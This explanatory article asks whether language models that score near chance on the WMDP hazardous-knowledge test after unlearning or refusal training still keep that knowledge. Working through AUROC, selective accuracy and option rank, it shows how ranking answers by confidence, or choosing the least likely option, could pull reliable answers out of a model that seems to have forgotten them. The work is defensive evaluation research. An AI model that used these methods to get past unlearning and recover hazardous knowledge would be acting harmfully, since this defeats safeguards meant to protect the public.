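# Hazardous knowledge that confidence ranking can reveal in models scoring near chance after unlearning or refusal training

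## Hazardous-knowledge tests, unlearning and refusal training

A language model that scores near chance on a test of dangerous biology could still be much more accurate on the answers it is most confident in. On a four-option test of 1,000 questions, where blind guessing would give 25%, a model could get 40 of its 50 most confident answers right, guess at the remaining 950, and score about 28% overall. Its developers may conclude from that average that it has almost none of the knowledge.

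Unlearning is further training, or direct editing of a model's internal numbers, meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, without aiming to remove the knowledge behind them. Either method may leave residual knowledge, which is targeted knowledge that still influences the model's answers or the scores it gives to possible answers.

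### The WMDP test

Most of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 four-option questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI convened more than twenty universities, consultants and industry partners to build it, according to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center's announcement accompanying the first release. Governments and large AI companies were already testing models for dangerous capabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that those tests were private, so outside researchers could not use them, and that they covered only a few specific routes to misuse. WMDP was meant to measure hazardous knowledge and to give unlearning researchers a common target.

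The WMDP question set is a proxy because a public list of questions and answers about weapons would itself be a hazard. Its questions cover material that is close to dangerous knowledge, correlates with it or is a component of it. Subject experts flagged questions they thought sensitive, and the team removed them. Two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export rules. A low WMDP score is therefore direct evidence about related knowledge but only indirect evidence about the most dangerous knowledge. The Center for AI Safety reports that unlearning aimed at the public material also removed knowledge of the questions it had held back.

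The tester gives the model a line naming the subject, then the question, four options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:". A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, called a logit. The scoring program compares only the logits of the four letters and takes the letter with the highest one as the model's pick. The choice is forced, so the model cannot refuse or answer that it does not know. Li and colleagues gave the model no worked examples. They ran everything through one standard software package, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's score.

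The program discards information about a model's confidence, as a harmless example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the question is which planet is the largest, and the correct option, Jupiter, is A. One model gives the four letters logits of 5.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, which convert to a probability of about 96% for A. Another gives them 2.1, 1.9, 1.7 and 1.6, which convert to about 32% for A, barely ahead of B at 26%. Both models get one mark because each gives A the highest probability.

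### Unlearning

The surest way to remove knowledge from a model would be to retrain it from scratch without the relevant text. Most people in the field, including Pan and Wang (2026) in *ICCU*, call the cost prohibitive. Unlearning instead starts from the finished model. Researchers collect a forget set of text containing the unwanted knowledge and a retain set representing everything the model should keep. In the common formulation that *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) sets out, they then train the model on a loss with two terms, one that worsens its performance on the forget set and one that preserves its general knowledge on the retain set.

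To remove a copyrighted book, developers can put the book in the forget set. Hazardous knowledge has no such clear boundary, so Li and colleagues did not use the WMDP questions for unlearning. They used the research papers the question writers had worked from for biology, and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. A drop in the WMDP score then means that the forgetting spread from those texts to questions about their content.

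One family of methods lowers the likelihood of the target text. Ordinary training makes the next word of a passage more probable, which lowers the loss. Gradient ascent, as *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, raises the loss instead. Because the loss has no upper limit, the procedure has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a case on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Gradient ascent left the model's general usefulness score at zero once it had to forget 5% of the authors, even with a penalty for drifting from the original model elsewhere. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a variant that adapts a technique for training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It treats the text to be forgotten as rejected answers and uses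 no preferred ones.

Another family scrambles the model's internal representations. The best-known member is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU fixes one layer and one random direction u, and trains the model on two quantities:

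- Forget term: the average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous text.
- Retain term: the average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia.

Here h(t) is the activation in the model under training, h₀(t) is the activation in a frozen copy of the original, and c sets the target size of the new activations. The training minimises the forget term plus a constant α times the retain term. Hazardous text thus becomes a large, meaningless vector at the chosen layer, which later layers have trouble processing, while ordinary text passes through almost as before. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. An earlier version pushed the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues dropped this after finding that the effect came from the size of the activations and hardly depended on their direction.

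Some methods fall outside these two families. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) adds a group of methods that train the model to explicitly reject questions about the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* lists others that find the responsible neurons or training examples and act only on those.

### Refusal training

Refusal training changes how a model responds to forbidden requests. Developers train the model on such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it does so routinely. This training does not target the model's knowledge, so a model may refuse to discuss a subject but still do well on a test of it.

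Li and colleagues, for example, slightly reworded one biology question and one cybersecurity question and put them to the ordinary chat model Yi-34B as open questions. The model refused both, yet it scored 75.3% on the biology part of WMDP. Two prompts are a very small sample, but the scoring method would lead us to expect this contrast, because a program that compares four answer letters gives the model no chance to refuse.

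A model that refuses to answer can score at or below chance, depending on how the tester treats refusals. If the model writes its answers freely and the tester marks each refusal as wrong, a model that always refuses scores zero. If the tester replaces each refusal with a random pick, it scores about 25%. Neither score reflects what the model would have chosen. Pan and Wang avoid this problem by reporting refusals as such. Their system leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies written refusal rules at run time. With it, Qwen3-14B refused 96.0% of the WMDP biology questions, 94.3% of the cybersecurity questions and 95.3% of the chemistry questions, but only 3.3% of the questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects. These are good results for a filter, but they don't measure how much hazardous knowledge the model still has.

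The two approaches are less distinct than their definitions suggest. The Center for AI Safety presented unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge, in contrast to safeguards that merely suppress it. Pan and Wang write that methods which update a model's weights often suppress behaviour and leave the knowledge in place. Li and colleagues had acknowledged that their own method, RMU, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. When they trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or suppressed it.

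### What "near chance" has meant in practice

The original RMU results of 2024 set the pattern. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, before and after unlearning.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

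Chemistry is missing because Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn it. They doubted that the gain in safety would justify the loss of ordinary chemical knowledge.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on Zephyr-7B. In the table, KL marks the penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to its original ones on text it should retain.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
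|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.4 | 45.8 | 48.6 | 58.6 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 34.9 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 54.2 |
| NPO + KL | 32.7 | 29.6 | 31.4 | 55.0 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 56.1 |
| Hallucination-Guided Unlearning | 24.8 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 57.7 |

The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method, which finds the neurons behind the model's unsupported statements and dampens them. They have not released their code, so the method's lead over the others still needs an independent check.

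Not all of these near-chance scores can be explained by guessing. A model that guesses on n four-option questions will score around 25%, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / n). The standard error is 1.2 percentage points for the 1,273 biology questions, 1.0 for cybersecurity and 2.1 for chemistry. A biology score of 24.8% is therefore consistent with guessing. The 31.2% that Zephyr-7B scored after RMU in 2024 is about five standard errors above chance. The model got some 397 questions right, where guessing would yield about 318 and would very rarely yield as many as 397. It still favours the right letter on some of the questions. This may be because it retains some knowledge, or because the wording of the options contains clues that a model can use without knowing any biology.

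A score far below 25% doesn't show ignorance either. Zhang and colleagues also used unlearning on ordinary school subjects in Zephyr-7B, and their method lowered its economics score to 14.2%. A model that must choose one of four letters and is right that rarely over many questions is avoiding the correct option, which requires some information about which option is correct.

Zephyr-7B is a small model from 2023, with about seven billion parameters. Researchers still use it because the first WMDP results did, so they can compare new methods with earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues say they chose their models to match the conventions of each benchmark. Results on Llama-3.1-8B, a somewhat newer model, are similar. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used that model with a version of WMDP without duplicate questions, and reports accuracies as low as 28.0% on cybersecurity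 with one combination of methods and 22.8% on biology with another. All of these models are open and most are small, so the scores are a better guide to how the methods compare than to how well they would work on the largest commercial systems.

### Why one average became the measure of success

Breaking a model also lowers its WMDP score, so researchers have to show that an unlearning method reduces the hazardous score while preserving other abilities. A pair of averages shows both compactly. Li and colleagues defined their goal as lowering accuracy on WMDP while maintaining performance on MMLU and a conversation test. Of the three older methods they tried on Zephyr-7B, two cut its conversation score from 7.33 to below 1.5 while leaving biology accuracy at 43.8% and 59.5%. RMU lowered biology accuracy to 31.2% and kept the conversation score at 7.10. Using one number for forgetting also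 lets a later paper add a row to an existing table, as the 2026 comparison does.

Li and colleagues noted that a model may hold more knowledge than its output shows, so they also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct option from a model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and they took this as evidence that RMU does more than hide the information. But the probe result is also an average over all the test questions, so a probe that was right about a small group of questions and guessed at the rest would also score slightly better than chance.

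In both cases, the reported results don't show whether the right answers are scattered at random, as a guesser's would be, or concentrated among the questions where the winning letter had a clear lead. The scoring program already reads the logits needed to check this, since it uses them to choose a letter. The logits also matter for the danger Li and colleagues had in mind when they chose accuracy as their measure. They imagined an adversary who uses the model through a company's interface and receives its output tokens and logits. That person could choose to act only on answers where one letter was well ahead of the other three.

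## What it means for a model to rank its right answers above its wrong ones

Ranking right answers above wrong ones can mean two things, and a model can do either without the other. Across questions, the model is more confident in the picks that turn out right than in those that turn out wrong. Within a single question, it scores the correct option higher than the wrong options. Someone who sorts answers by confidence and acts only on those where one letter is well ahead is relying on the ranking across questions. The ranking within a question matters when the pick is wrong, because the correct option may still be a close second, or may reliably come last.

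### Ranking across questions

A confidence score is any number that should be higher when a model's answer is more likely to be right. On a forced-choice test, the simplest one is the probability the model gives to the letter it chooses. Suppose a model answers eight four-option questions. It gets two right, with confidence 0.62 and 0.48, and six wrong, with confidence 0.55, 0.40, 0.35, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.29. Its accuracy is 25%, which is chance level.

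The usual measure of separation is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn wrong one. To calculate it, we compare every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of right answers × number of wrong answers)

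The two right answers and six wrong ones form 12 pairs. The right answer at 0.62 ranks above all six wrong ones, and the right answer at 0.48 ranks above five, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 0 means that every wrong answer has a higher score than every right one. Eight questions are too few to support a conclusion, since shuffling the confidence scores at random would give an AUROC of 11/12 or higher one time in 14.

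People who want to use the answers also need to know how accurate the top of the list is. Sort all N answers from most to least confident and keep the first k:

- Coverage: c = k / N.
- Selective accuracy: A(c) = (right answers among the k kept) / k.
- Risk: R(c) = 1 − A(c).

The risk-coverage curve plots R(c) against c as k runs from 1 to N. For the eight questions it begins at zero and ends at 75%:

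| Answers kept | Coverage | Right answers kept | Selective accuracy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 75% | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 8 | 100% | 2 | 25% | 75% |

*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) compares ways of measuring confidence by averaging A(c) over every level of coverage. For the eight answers here, that average is 0.49, and even a perfect ranking would reach only 0.55 because only two of them are right. This makes the average hard to compare between models with different accuracy, such as the same model before and after unlearning. By contrast, an AUROC of 0.5 means that the ranking doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever the model's accuracy.

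AUROC can be low even when a model's most confident answers are reliable, because it gives equal weight to the whole list. A model that gets 40 of its 50 most confident answers right and guesses at another 950 questions has an AUROC of only about 0.57. The same model's selective accuracy at 5% coverage is 80%, so a tester looking for a small reliable group needs both numbers.

### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. The standard summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. A model that gives 25% confidence on every four-option question, and gets 25% of them right, has a calibration error of zero. But all its answers tie in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5 and confidence can't be used to pick out a subset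 of answers that is more accurate than the rest.

The eight-question model, by contrast, is poorly calibrated but ranks its answers well. Its average confidence is 42% and its accuracy is 25%, yet it orders 11 of 12 pairs correctly. Multiplying every score by 0.6 would lower the average to 25% without changing the order, so the AUROC would stay the same.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, makes the same point with two more accurate models. Model A reports 90% confidence on everything and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model B's calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 percentage points, against zero for Model A, yet only Model B's confidence shows which answers to trust. We therefore can't tell from an unlearned model's calibration whether sorting its answers by confidence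 would work.

### Choosing a confidence score

The four letter probabilities can be turned into a confidence score in several ways. Testers can take the top probability itself, or the gap between the top option and the runner-up. They can also use entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is 0 bits when one letter has all the probability and 2 bits when the four are equal, so low entropy means high confidence. These scores can disagree, as two questions with invented numbers show:

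| Probabilities of the four options | Top probability | Gap to runner-up | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.28 bits |
| 0.46, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 1.85 bits |

The model is more confident on the question in the upper row when confidence is measured by top probability or entropy, but more confident on the other question when it is measured by gap. In the upper row, the model has nearly ruled out two options but can hardly choose between the remaining two, and only the gap score is low in such cases. They would be common for a model that could still dismiss obviously wrong options but had lost the knowledge needed to choose between the rest. The gap may be the better score for such a model, though only a test could confirm this.

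When a company's interface returns text without probabilities, users can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or check how often it repeats the same answer. Stated confidence is coarse. Shrivastava and two co-authors found that GPT-4 gave the same score, 0.9, to half of the examples across 12 datasets. Coarse scores produce ties, and how ties are counted can decide the result. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a test that divides a model's confidence into high and low to check whether it tracks correctness. With the dividing line at each model's median, 31 of 33 models passed when scores equal to the median counted as high, and 28 of the 33 failed when those scores counted as low.

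Shrivastava and colleagues avoided the coarse scale by showing the model two questions with its own answers and asking which answer it was more confident in. They combined many such comparisons into a ranking using methods for rating chess players and online gamers. Across 14 multiple-choice datasets and five large models from 2023 and 2024, this raised the average selective accuracy over all coverages by 3.5 percentage points compared with asking for a numeric confidence score.

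In one of their side experiments, they hid GPT-4o's answers from it and asked only which question would be harder for it. The resulting ranking scored 81.9%, compared with 87.2% when the answers were visible and 84.0% when the model was asked directly for a number. Much of an ordinary model's ability to rank its answers may therefore come from recognising hard questions. Recognising them doesn't help a model that guesses at every question, because its guesses are right 25% of the time whether the question is easy or hard. If confidence separates right from wrong answers in a model near chance, the model must have information that favours the correct option on at least some questions.

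### How well ordinary models rank their answers

Measurements on ordinary models show roughly what AUROC to expect. In his signal-detection study, Cacioli asked four open models with seven to nine billion parameters 5,000 trivia questions. The models wrote free-form answers, and he used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as its confidence score. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.85 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for the Llama model and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma.

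Of the four models, the Llama base model had the lowest accuracy and the highest AUROC, while Gemma had the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and on a second set of 3,000 questions accuracy had no relation to how informative confidence was. Cacioli also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Accuracy fell in all four models as temperature rose, but in three of them confidence stayed about as informative as before. So a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a drop in AUROC, at least when added randomness causes the drop in accuracy. Unlearning changes the weights, so its effect could be different.

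These figures come from a corrected version of the study. The original scoring program missed 53% of one model's right answers because it often failed to detect a right answer inside a longer sentence. Correcting this lowered Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.79. WMDP's lettered options avoid this problem when the program reads the model's choice from the scores for each letter.

The AUROC also depends on the subject. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, and asked for an answer to each and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came in equal numbers from six groups of subjects. The table shows the average AUROC over all 33 models and the results for two of them.

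| Subject group | Average of 33 models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 0.889 | 0.495 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 0.619 | 0.501 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 0.754 | 0.490 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 0.485 | 0.502 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 0.573 | 0.503 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 over all subjects together, which doesn't show that its confidence was useless on natural science. But the natural science figure rests on 171 questions, of which the model got only seven wrong. With so few errors and no ties, chance alone would give the AUROC a standard error of about 0.11. Ties can also explain why the value is slightly below 0.5. If all seven wrong answers and all but five of the 164 right ones had the same top confidence, the AUROC would be 0.485. The figure is better read as a failure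 to separate right answers from wrong ones than as a tendency to give wrong answers higher confidence.

The evidence on Gemma 3 1B is much firmer. The model made between 112 and 185 errors in each of the six groups, and its AUROC was always within 0.01 of 0.5. Its overall accuracy was 38.8%, above the 25% expected from guessing, so a model can have some knowledge of a subject even when its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

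A single model's pattern across subjects is mostly unreliable in this data. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's six subject values in one half correlated only 0.16 with those in the other. The averages over 33 models are steadier. Applied subjects ranked first in all 500 resamplings, and natural science was in the bottom two in 92% of them. In the trivia study too, confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so confidence may be less informative on its questions even before unlearning. Testers would need the original model's AUROC on the same questions to know how much unlearning had changed it.

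A model scoring near chance makes many errors. At 25% accuracy, it would get about 318 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions right and 955 wrong. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 would then be about 0.02, or about 0.03 for the 408 chemistry questions. An AUROC of 0.57 on the biology questions would be hard to attribute to chance.

An AUROC describes one confidence score on one task and may not carry over to another. Twenty of the atlas models also took a separate set of tests, mostly two-option questions, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Cacioli found no correlation between a model's AUROC on these tests and its AUROC for stated confidence on MMLU.

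Refusals can also distort the result. Cacioli at first reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, withdrew its right answers more often than its wrong ones. He later traced this to 71 questions that the model had declined to answer, which the software had recorded as wrong answers that the model chose to keep. In the corrected data the model withdrew 95% of its right answers, but it made only six errors, too few to tell whether its withdrawals were related to correctness. Its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.769. The same mistake could affect many more answers when testing a model trained to refuse, unless the test is forced choice or leaves refusals out of the calculation.

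### Ranking within a question

The simplest measure of ranking within a question is option rank, the correct option's place when we order the four options by the model's scores, with 1 as the highest. Margin is the correct option's score minus the score of the best wrong option, so it also shows how close the two were. Suppose a model asked for the largest planet gives Saturn a score of 2.0, Jupiter 1.7, Mars 0.4 and Venus 0.1. Jupiter's option rank is 2 and its margin is −0.3. Accuracy counts this answer as wrong, the same as if the model had ranked Jupiter last.

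Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built a definition of knowledge on this kind of ranking. For each question they form every possible pair of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A model has full knowledge of a fact when K is 1. A four-option question with one correct option has three right-wrong pairs, so K equals (4 − option rank) / 3. K is 2/3 for the model that ranks Jupiter second, and a random order gives 1/2 on average.

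K resembles AUROC in that both measure how often something correct scores higher than something incorrect. But AUROC compares the model's picks across different questions, while K compares the options within each question, so the two can differ widely. A model that always ranks the correct option second of four has an accuracy of 0% and a K of 2/3, but its AUROC is undefined because it has no right answers to compare with its wrong ones. The eight-question model ranked the correct option first on two questions. If it ranked the correct option second on two others, third on two and last on two, its average K is 1/2, the same as for random ordering, although its AUROC is 11/12.

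Gekhman and colleagues prefer to compare answers to the same question because a model may recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. They wanted to find out whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs express, so they calculated K with different scores and compared the results. Three of the scores were external, meaning that they used only the model's output probabilities:

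- the probability of generating the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model, when asked to check the answer, would call it correct

The internal score came from a linear probe, a classifier of the model's activations, which they trained on about 2,000 separate questions.

They tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as who a person is married to or which company makes a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer if it was missing. A second language model graded the answers. The internal score gave a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative advantage was 40%; it was 14% for Llama-3-8B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

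In one of their examples, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two of the candidate answers were correct: "Volvo", which Gemma had generated, and "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, which the researchers added because it appeared in none of the 1,000 samples. Pairing each of these with each of the four wrong candidates gives eight pairs. Ranking by the probability of generating each answer put "BMW" far ahead and ordered only three pairs correctly, so K was 3/8. Asking the model to check each answer raised K to 5/8, and the internal classifier ordered all eight pairs correctly. Because K for the same model and fact ranged from 3/8 to 1 depending on the score, a claim about residual knowledge has to specify which score the tester used.

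In 9% of questions, the model never generated the reference answer in 1,000 samples, but the classifier ranked it first. These include the 7.2% of questions in which none of the samples was correct and the model gave the reference answer less than a 1% chance. A multiple-choice test can detect some of this knowledge because the correct answer is always among the options. Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and always adding the reference answer to the samples raised it to 32.0%.

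These results come from ordinary models with no unlearning, and the classifier needs access to activations that outside users of commercial models don't have. The study also used only one wording of each question, while the full definition averages over all wordings. Still, it shows that a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

### When the correct option comes last

A model could also rank the options in reverse. If the correct option were ranked last on every question, accuracy and K would both be zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could get every question right by choosing the option the model ranked last. A weaker tendency would also be useful. If the correct option were last on 70 of 100 questions and in each of the other three places on 10, choosing the last-ranked option would be right 70% of the time, compared with 10% for the model's own picks.

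This is different from an AUROC below 0.5, where wrong picks have more confidence than right ones. In that case, keeping the least confident answers instead of the most confident gives a more accurate group without changing any answer, whereas the least-likely rule replaces the answers.

A score below chance doesn't show that choosing the model's least likely option would work. Zhang and colleagues' unlearned model scored 14.2% on economics, so it ranked the correct option second, third or last on the other 85.8% of questions. If those were spread evenly over the three ranks, choosing the least likely option would be right 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. If the correct option was last on all of them, it would be right 85.8% of the time. The correct option's rank on each question would show which case is closer to the truth. A tester looking for the rank that is most often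 correct should choose it on one half of the questions and measure its accuracy on the other, because the best of four ranks will look better than chance even when the order is random.

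## How much knowledge a chance-level average can hide

An unlearned model can know a fair number of the answers and still score close to 25%. A simple argument against sorting its answers by confidence is therefore wrong to infer from chance-level accuracy that the model knows nothing about the subject. The argument's next step is that a model that knows nothing can't be more confident when it happens to be right, which is sound given a precise definition of knowing nothing.

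### What an overall score allows

Suppose a model answers a fraction a of N questions correctly, and a tester keeps the most confident fraction c of its answers. The tester then has cN answers. At most aN of them can be right, because the model gave only that many right answers in all. Selective accuracy therefore has a ceiling:

A(c) ≤ min(1, a/c)

A model that scores 25% overall could be right on every question in the quarter it answers most confidently, and its accuracy on the most confident half could be as high as 50%. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, that quarter would contain about 318 correct answers.

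In that extreme case the model would get all the other 955 questions wrong. Blind guessing would get about 239 of them right, so the model would have to avoid the correct option every time. A more realistic estimate assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a fraction k of the answers, then:

a = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (4a − 1)/3

A model that scores 28% would know 4% of the answers, or about 51 of the 1,273. Guessing at the other 1,222 would add about 305 right answers, for a total of 356. If the 51 known answers also have the highest confidence, selective accuracy at any coverage of k or more is 1/4 + 3k/(4c):

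| Coverage | Answers kept | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 51 | 100% |
| 10% | 127 | 55% |
| 20% | 255 | 40% |
| 50% | 637 | 31% |
| 100% | 1,273 | 28% |

This model's AUROC is only about 0.57. The 51 known answers rank above every wrong answer, but the other 305 right answers are lucky guesses, which rank above a wrong answer half the time. The AUROC is the average over all 356 right answers, (51 × 1 + 305 × 0.5) / 356.

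The same formula gives an estimate for the original 2024 RMU results. The last column assumes that every known answer ranks above every guess, which can't be confirmed from the published averages.

| Model and subject | Accuracy after unlearning | Share known | Questions known | Accuracy of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, biology | 34.0% | 12.0% | 153 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 31.2% | 8.3% | 105 | 87% |
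| Yi-34B, cybersecurity | 29.0% | 5.3% | 106 | 65% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 28.2% | 4.3% | 85 | 57% |

Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on biology before unlearning, which corresponds to about 657 known answers. By this estimate, RMU removed or suppressed about five in six of them. The estimates are rough, since a standard error of 1.2 percentage points in the biology score corresponds to about 21 known answers.

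They also depend on knowledge being all or nothing. A model may rule out one or two wrong options and guess among the rest. The next table shows three models that all score 28%. Each has some knowledge of the stated share of questions, ranks those questions first and guesses on all the others.

| What the model can do | Share of questions | Accuracy on them | Accuracy of the top 10% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
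| Knows the answer | 4% | 100% | 55% | 0.57 |
| Rules out two wrong options | 12% | 50% | 50% | 0.57 |
| Rules out one wrong option | 36% | 33% | 33% | 0.55 |

The model with knowledge of 4% of the answers gives 51 answers that someone could rely on, while the model that can rule out only one option gives none. The two models have the same overall accuracy and similar AUROCs, and only the accuracy of their most confident answers clearly distinguishes them.

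A model can even retain part of a subject and score exactly 25% if it does worse than guessing on the rest. If it retains 10% of the answers, its accuracy on the other 90% must be (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 16.7%. On the biology questions, it would retain 127 answers and get about 191 of the other 1,146 right, where guessing would give about 286. Bad luck can't plausibly explain a shortfall that large, so the model would have to pick wrong options more often than guessing would. If the 127 retained answers rank first by confidence, the top 10% of answers are all correct and the AUROC is 0.70.

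Unlearning could produce such a mixture if, for example, gradient ascent pushed the correct option below the wrong ones on some questions and left others almost unchanged. Models can score well below chance, as Zephyr-7B did on economics (14.2%).

### Detecting residual knowledge in a test of limited size

A model's true accuracy can be higher than 25% even when it scores 25% on a test. A model that knew 40 of the biology answers and guessed at the rest would score 27.4% on average, but about one time in 40, unlucky guesses would bring its score down to 25% or lower. Whether a test can detect a small amount of knowledge depends on how much the score would vary if the model knew nothing.

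The standard error of a guesser's accuracy is larger for the most confident 10% of answers than for the whole test, because that group has fewer answers. The standard error of a guesser's AUROC is √((r + w + 1) / (12rw)), where r and w are the numbers of right and wrong answers. The table compares the measures for the 28% model when its 51 known answers are at the top of the confidence ranking.

| Measure | Expected from guessing | Standard error | Result for the 28% model | Standard errors above guessing |
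|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,273 questions | 25% | 1.2 points | 28% | 2.5 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.57 | 4.0 |
| Accuracy of the top 10% | 25% | 3.8 points | 55% | 7.8 |

The 51 known answers give the model about 38 more right answers than guessing would. Luck alone typically changes the number of right answers by about 15 either way in the full test, but by only about 5 among the 127 most confident answers, where the surplus is still about 38.

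The last row combines two effects. The model is slightly more accurate than a guesser overall, and its right answers are concentrated among its most confident ones. A tester can isolate the effect of confidence by shuffling the confidence scores among the answers, which keeps overall accuracy at 28%. The top 10% would then be 28% accurate on average, with a standard error of 3.8 points. The actual 55% is still about 7 standard errors higher.

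The measures also differ in how many answers a model must know for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting that knowledge. In a one-sided test with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number is about 51 for overall accuracy, 31 for AUROC and 16 for accuracy on the most confident 10% of answers. A tester could therefore find nothing unusual in the average and still find clear evidence of knowledge in the most confident answers.

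This advantage depends on the known answers being near the top of the confidence ranking. If the 51 known answers were scattered through it at random, AUROC would be about 0.5 and the top 10% would be no more accurate than the rest, but overall accuracy would still be 28%, so finding no separation by confidence doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Testers also need to choose the cutoff before they see the results, because the best of many cutoffs will look good even for a model that is guessing.

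Psychologists have mistaken null results from weak tests for evidence of ignorance before. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a meta-analysis by Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks of 67 experiments in which people learned a pattern, apparently without being aware of it. Every experiment had reported awareness scores that were not significantly above chance, but the pooled scores were clearly above chance. The average experiment had only about a 20% probability of detecting awareness if it was there.

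### When confidence cannot help

The second half of the argument, that a model with no knowledge can't have useful confidence, has a short proof. Let S be the scores a model gives to the four options of a question, and let Y be the letter of the correct option. Suppose that each letter is correct on a quarter of the questions, and that S is independent of Y, so that the scores give no information about which letter is correct. The model's pick is the letter with the highest score, which we can write as f(S). For any particular set of scores s:

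P(pick is right | S = s) = P(Y = f(s) | S = s) = P(Y = f(s)) = 1/4

The first equality follows from the definition of a correct pick, the second from independence, and the third from the balanced answer key. The chance of being right is 1/4 whatever the scores are, so it is 1/4 at every level of any confidence measure calculated from them, such as the top probability, the gap to the runner-up or entropy. Expected selective accuracy is 25% at every coverage, and the expected AUROC is 0.5. Choosing the model's least likely option doesn't help either, since that choice also depends only on S.

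The proof requires a balanced answer key. Suppose B is correct on 40% of questions and each other letter on 20%. A model that knows nothing might pick B with high confidence on some questions and other letters with low confidence on the rest. Its confident answers would be right 40% of the time and its unconfident answers 20%, even though its scores are independent of the key. Testers can prevent this by shuffling the options so that each letter is correct equally often.

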